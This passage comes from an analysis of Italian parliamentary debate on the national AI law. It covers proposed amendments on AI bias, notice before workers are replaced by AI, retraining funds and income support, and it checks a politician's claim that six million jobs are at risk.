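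The best-documented exchange was about bias. In May 2025 Enrico Cappelletti asked the committees to define "AI bias" in the bill as systematic and unjustified results that harm particular social groups. Christian Di Sanzo of the Democratic Party supported him, citing software that compares job applicants' CVs. According to Camera dei deputati's *Commissioni riunite* (2025), the undersecretary Alessio Butti replied that the AI Act had no such definition and that scientists had not agreed on one, though he accepted the need to improve the data that AI systems use. Emma Pavanelli then asked why, if consistency with EU law was the aim, the government had just opposed her amendment adopting the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Butti's objection was reasonable, since a definition of bias with no obligation attached would have protected nobody, but Pavanelli's question was also a good one. The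 committees rejected both amendments.

### Replacement, retraining and the six million jobs

Existing law gives much less protection to workers whose jobs are automated. An employer may dismiss a worker because of a genuine reorganisation, including one that introduces new technology. A judge can check that the reorganisation is real, that it explains the dismissal, and that the company had no other suitable job to offer, but cannot rule that the company should have kept the worker instead of buying software. Larger employers planning at least five dismissals within 120 days must consult the unions first. Consultation may reduce the number of dismissals or improve their terms, but the unions cannot veto them.

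Nave was right that the law does not prevent companies from replacing workers with AI, but his party's proposals would not have prevented it either. In the Senate, Orfeo Mazzella and two colleagues proposed that companies give workers and unions six months' notice before replacing staff with AI. This would have given people time to train or look for work, but the party did not include it in its amendments to the articles on work on the Chamber floor.

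Nave told the Senate that "we already know" AI will put almost six million jobs at risk by 2030, but he named no source. The closest match is a study that Censis, a social research institute, and Confcooperative, an association of cooperatives, published in January 2025. It estimated that AI would affect about 15 million Italian workers by 2035. Of these, six million were in jobs with a high risk of replacement, while nine million were more likely to work alongside AI. If this was Nave's source, he changed the date from 2035 to 2030. The study also measured how exposed jobs are, not how many will disappear.

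Six million is still about a quarter of everyone in work in Italy, so even a much smaller loss would be serious. How fast any jobs are lost depends partly on how quickly companies adopt AI. Istat, the national statistics office, found that 16.4 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, twice the share in 2024. Employment statistics do not record why jobs disappear, so they do not directly measure how many AI has replaced.

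The party's main funding proposal, an amendment by Dario Carotenuto, would have added 10 million euros a year to the Fondo nuove competenze, a fund that helps companies pay for the hours their employees spend in training. That is less than two euros a year for each of the six million jobs Nave described as in danger. The budget committee objected that the amendment lacked proper costing and funding, although Carotenuto had named another fund to take the money from, and the Chamber then ruled it inadmissible.

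Giuseppe Conte's second government created the Fondo nuove competenze in 2020. Its latest round opened in early 2025 with about 730 million euros and includes training in AI. Workers therefore already had some public support for retraining, but the AI law adds none. Camusso said that employment was growing mainly among people over fifty, while the debate about skills focused on schools.

Mazzella also raised income support for people who lose their jobs anyway. In the September debate he quoted Elon Musk's prediction that probably nobody will have a job in future and that everyone will receive a universal income, which Musk considered 80 per cent likely. Mazzella was more concerned with the transition and, according to the Senato della Repubblica, asked senators to remember the support for people leaving work that his party had always defended. He did not name a benefit or an amount. Conte's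 first government had introduced the citizens' income, a benefit for poor households, in 2019, and Giorgia Meloni's government had replaced it with narrower benefits from 2024.

Musk's forecast is weak evidence for an Italian welfare reform, and Mazzella did not need it. Employees who lose their jobs can already claim unemployment benefit for up to two years. The case for further support is stronger for people who are still out of work after that, or who never qualified.

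The party came closest to turning this idea into law with Tucci's amendment 5.7. According to AssoSoftware, it would have added shorter working hours, remote work and income supplements to the law's principles for economic development, with particular attention to vulnerable workers shut out of the new labour market. It would have left later laws to set the number of hours and create any entitlement to payment. Tino Magni of the Greens and Left Alliance was more specific in the Senate, where he called for sharing out work by cutting the week to 30 or 35 hours without loss of pay. He recalled that the week had fallen from 48 hours to 40 during earlier waves of automation.

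The majority left the study of these changes to the observatory. Carotenuto had proposed that the observatory report to parliament by 30 June each year on the economic and social effects of AI in the labour market. Such a report would have cost almost nothing. Without this requirement, Article 12 does not oblige the observatory to publish its findings. In December 2025 the labour ministry adopted non-binding guidelines for employers on introducing AI at work.
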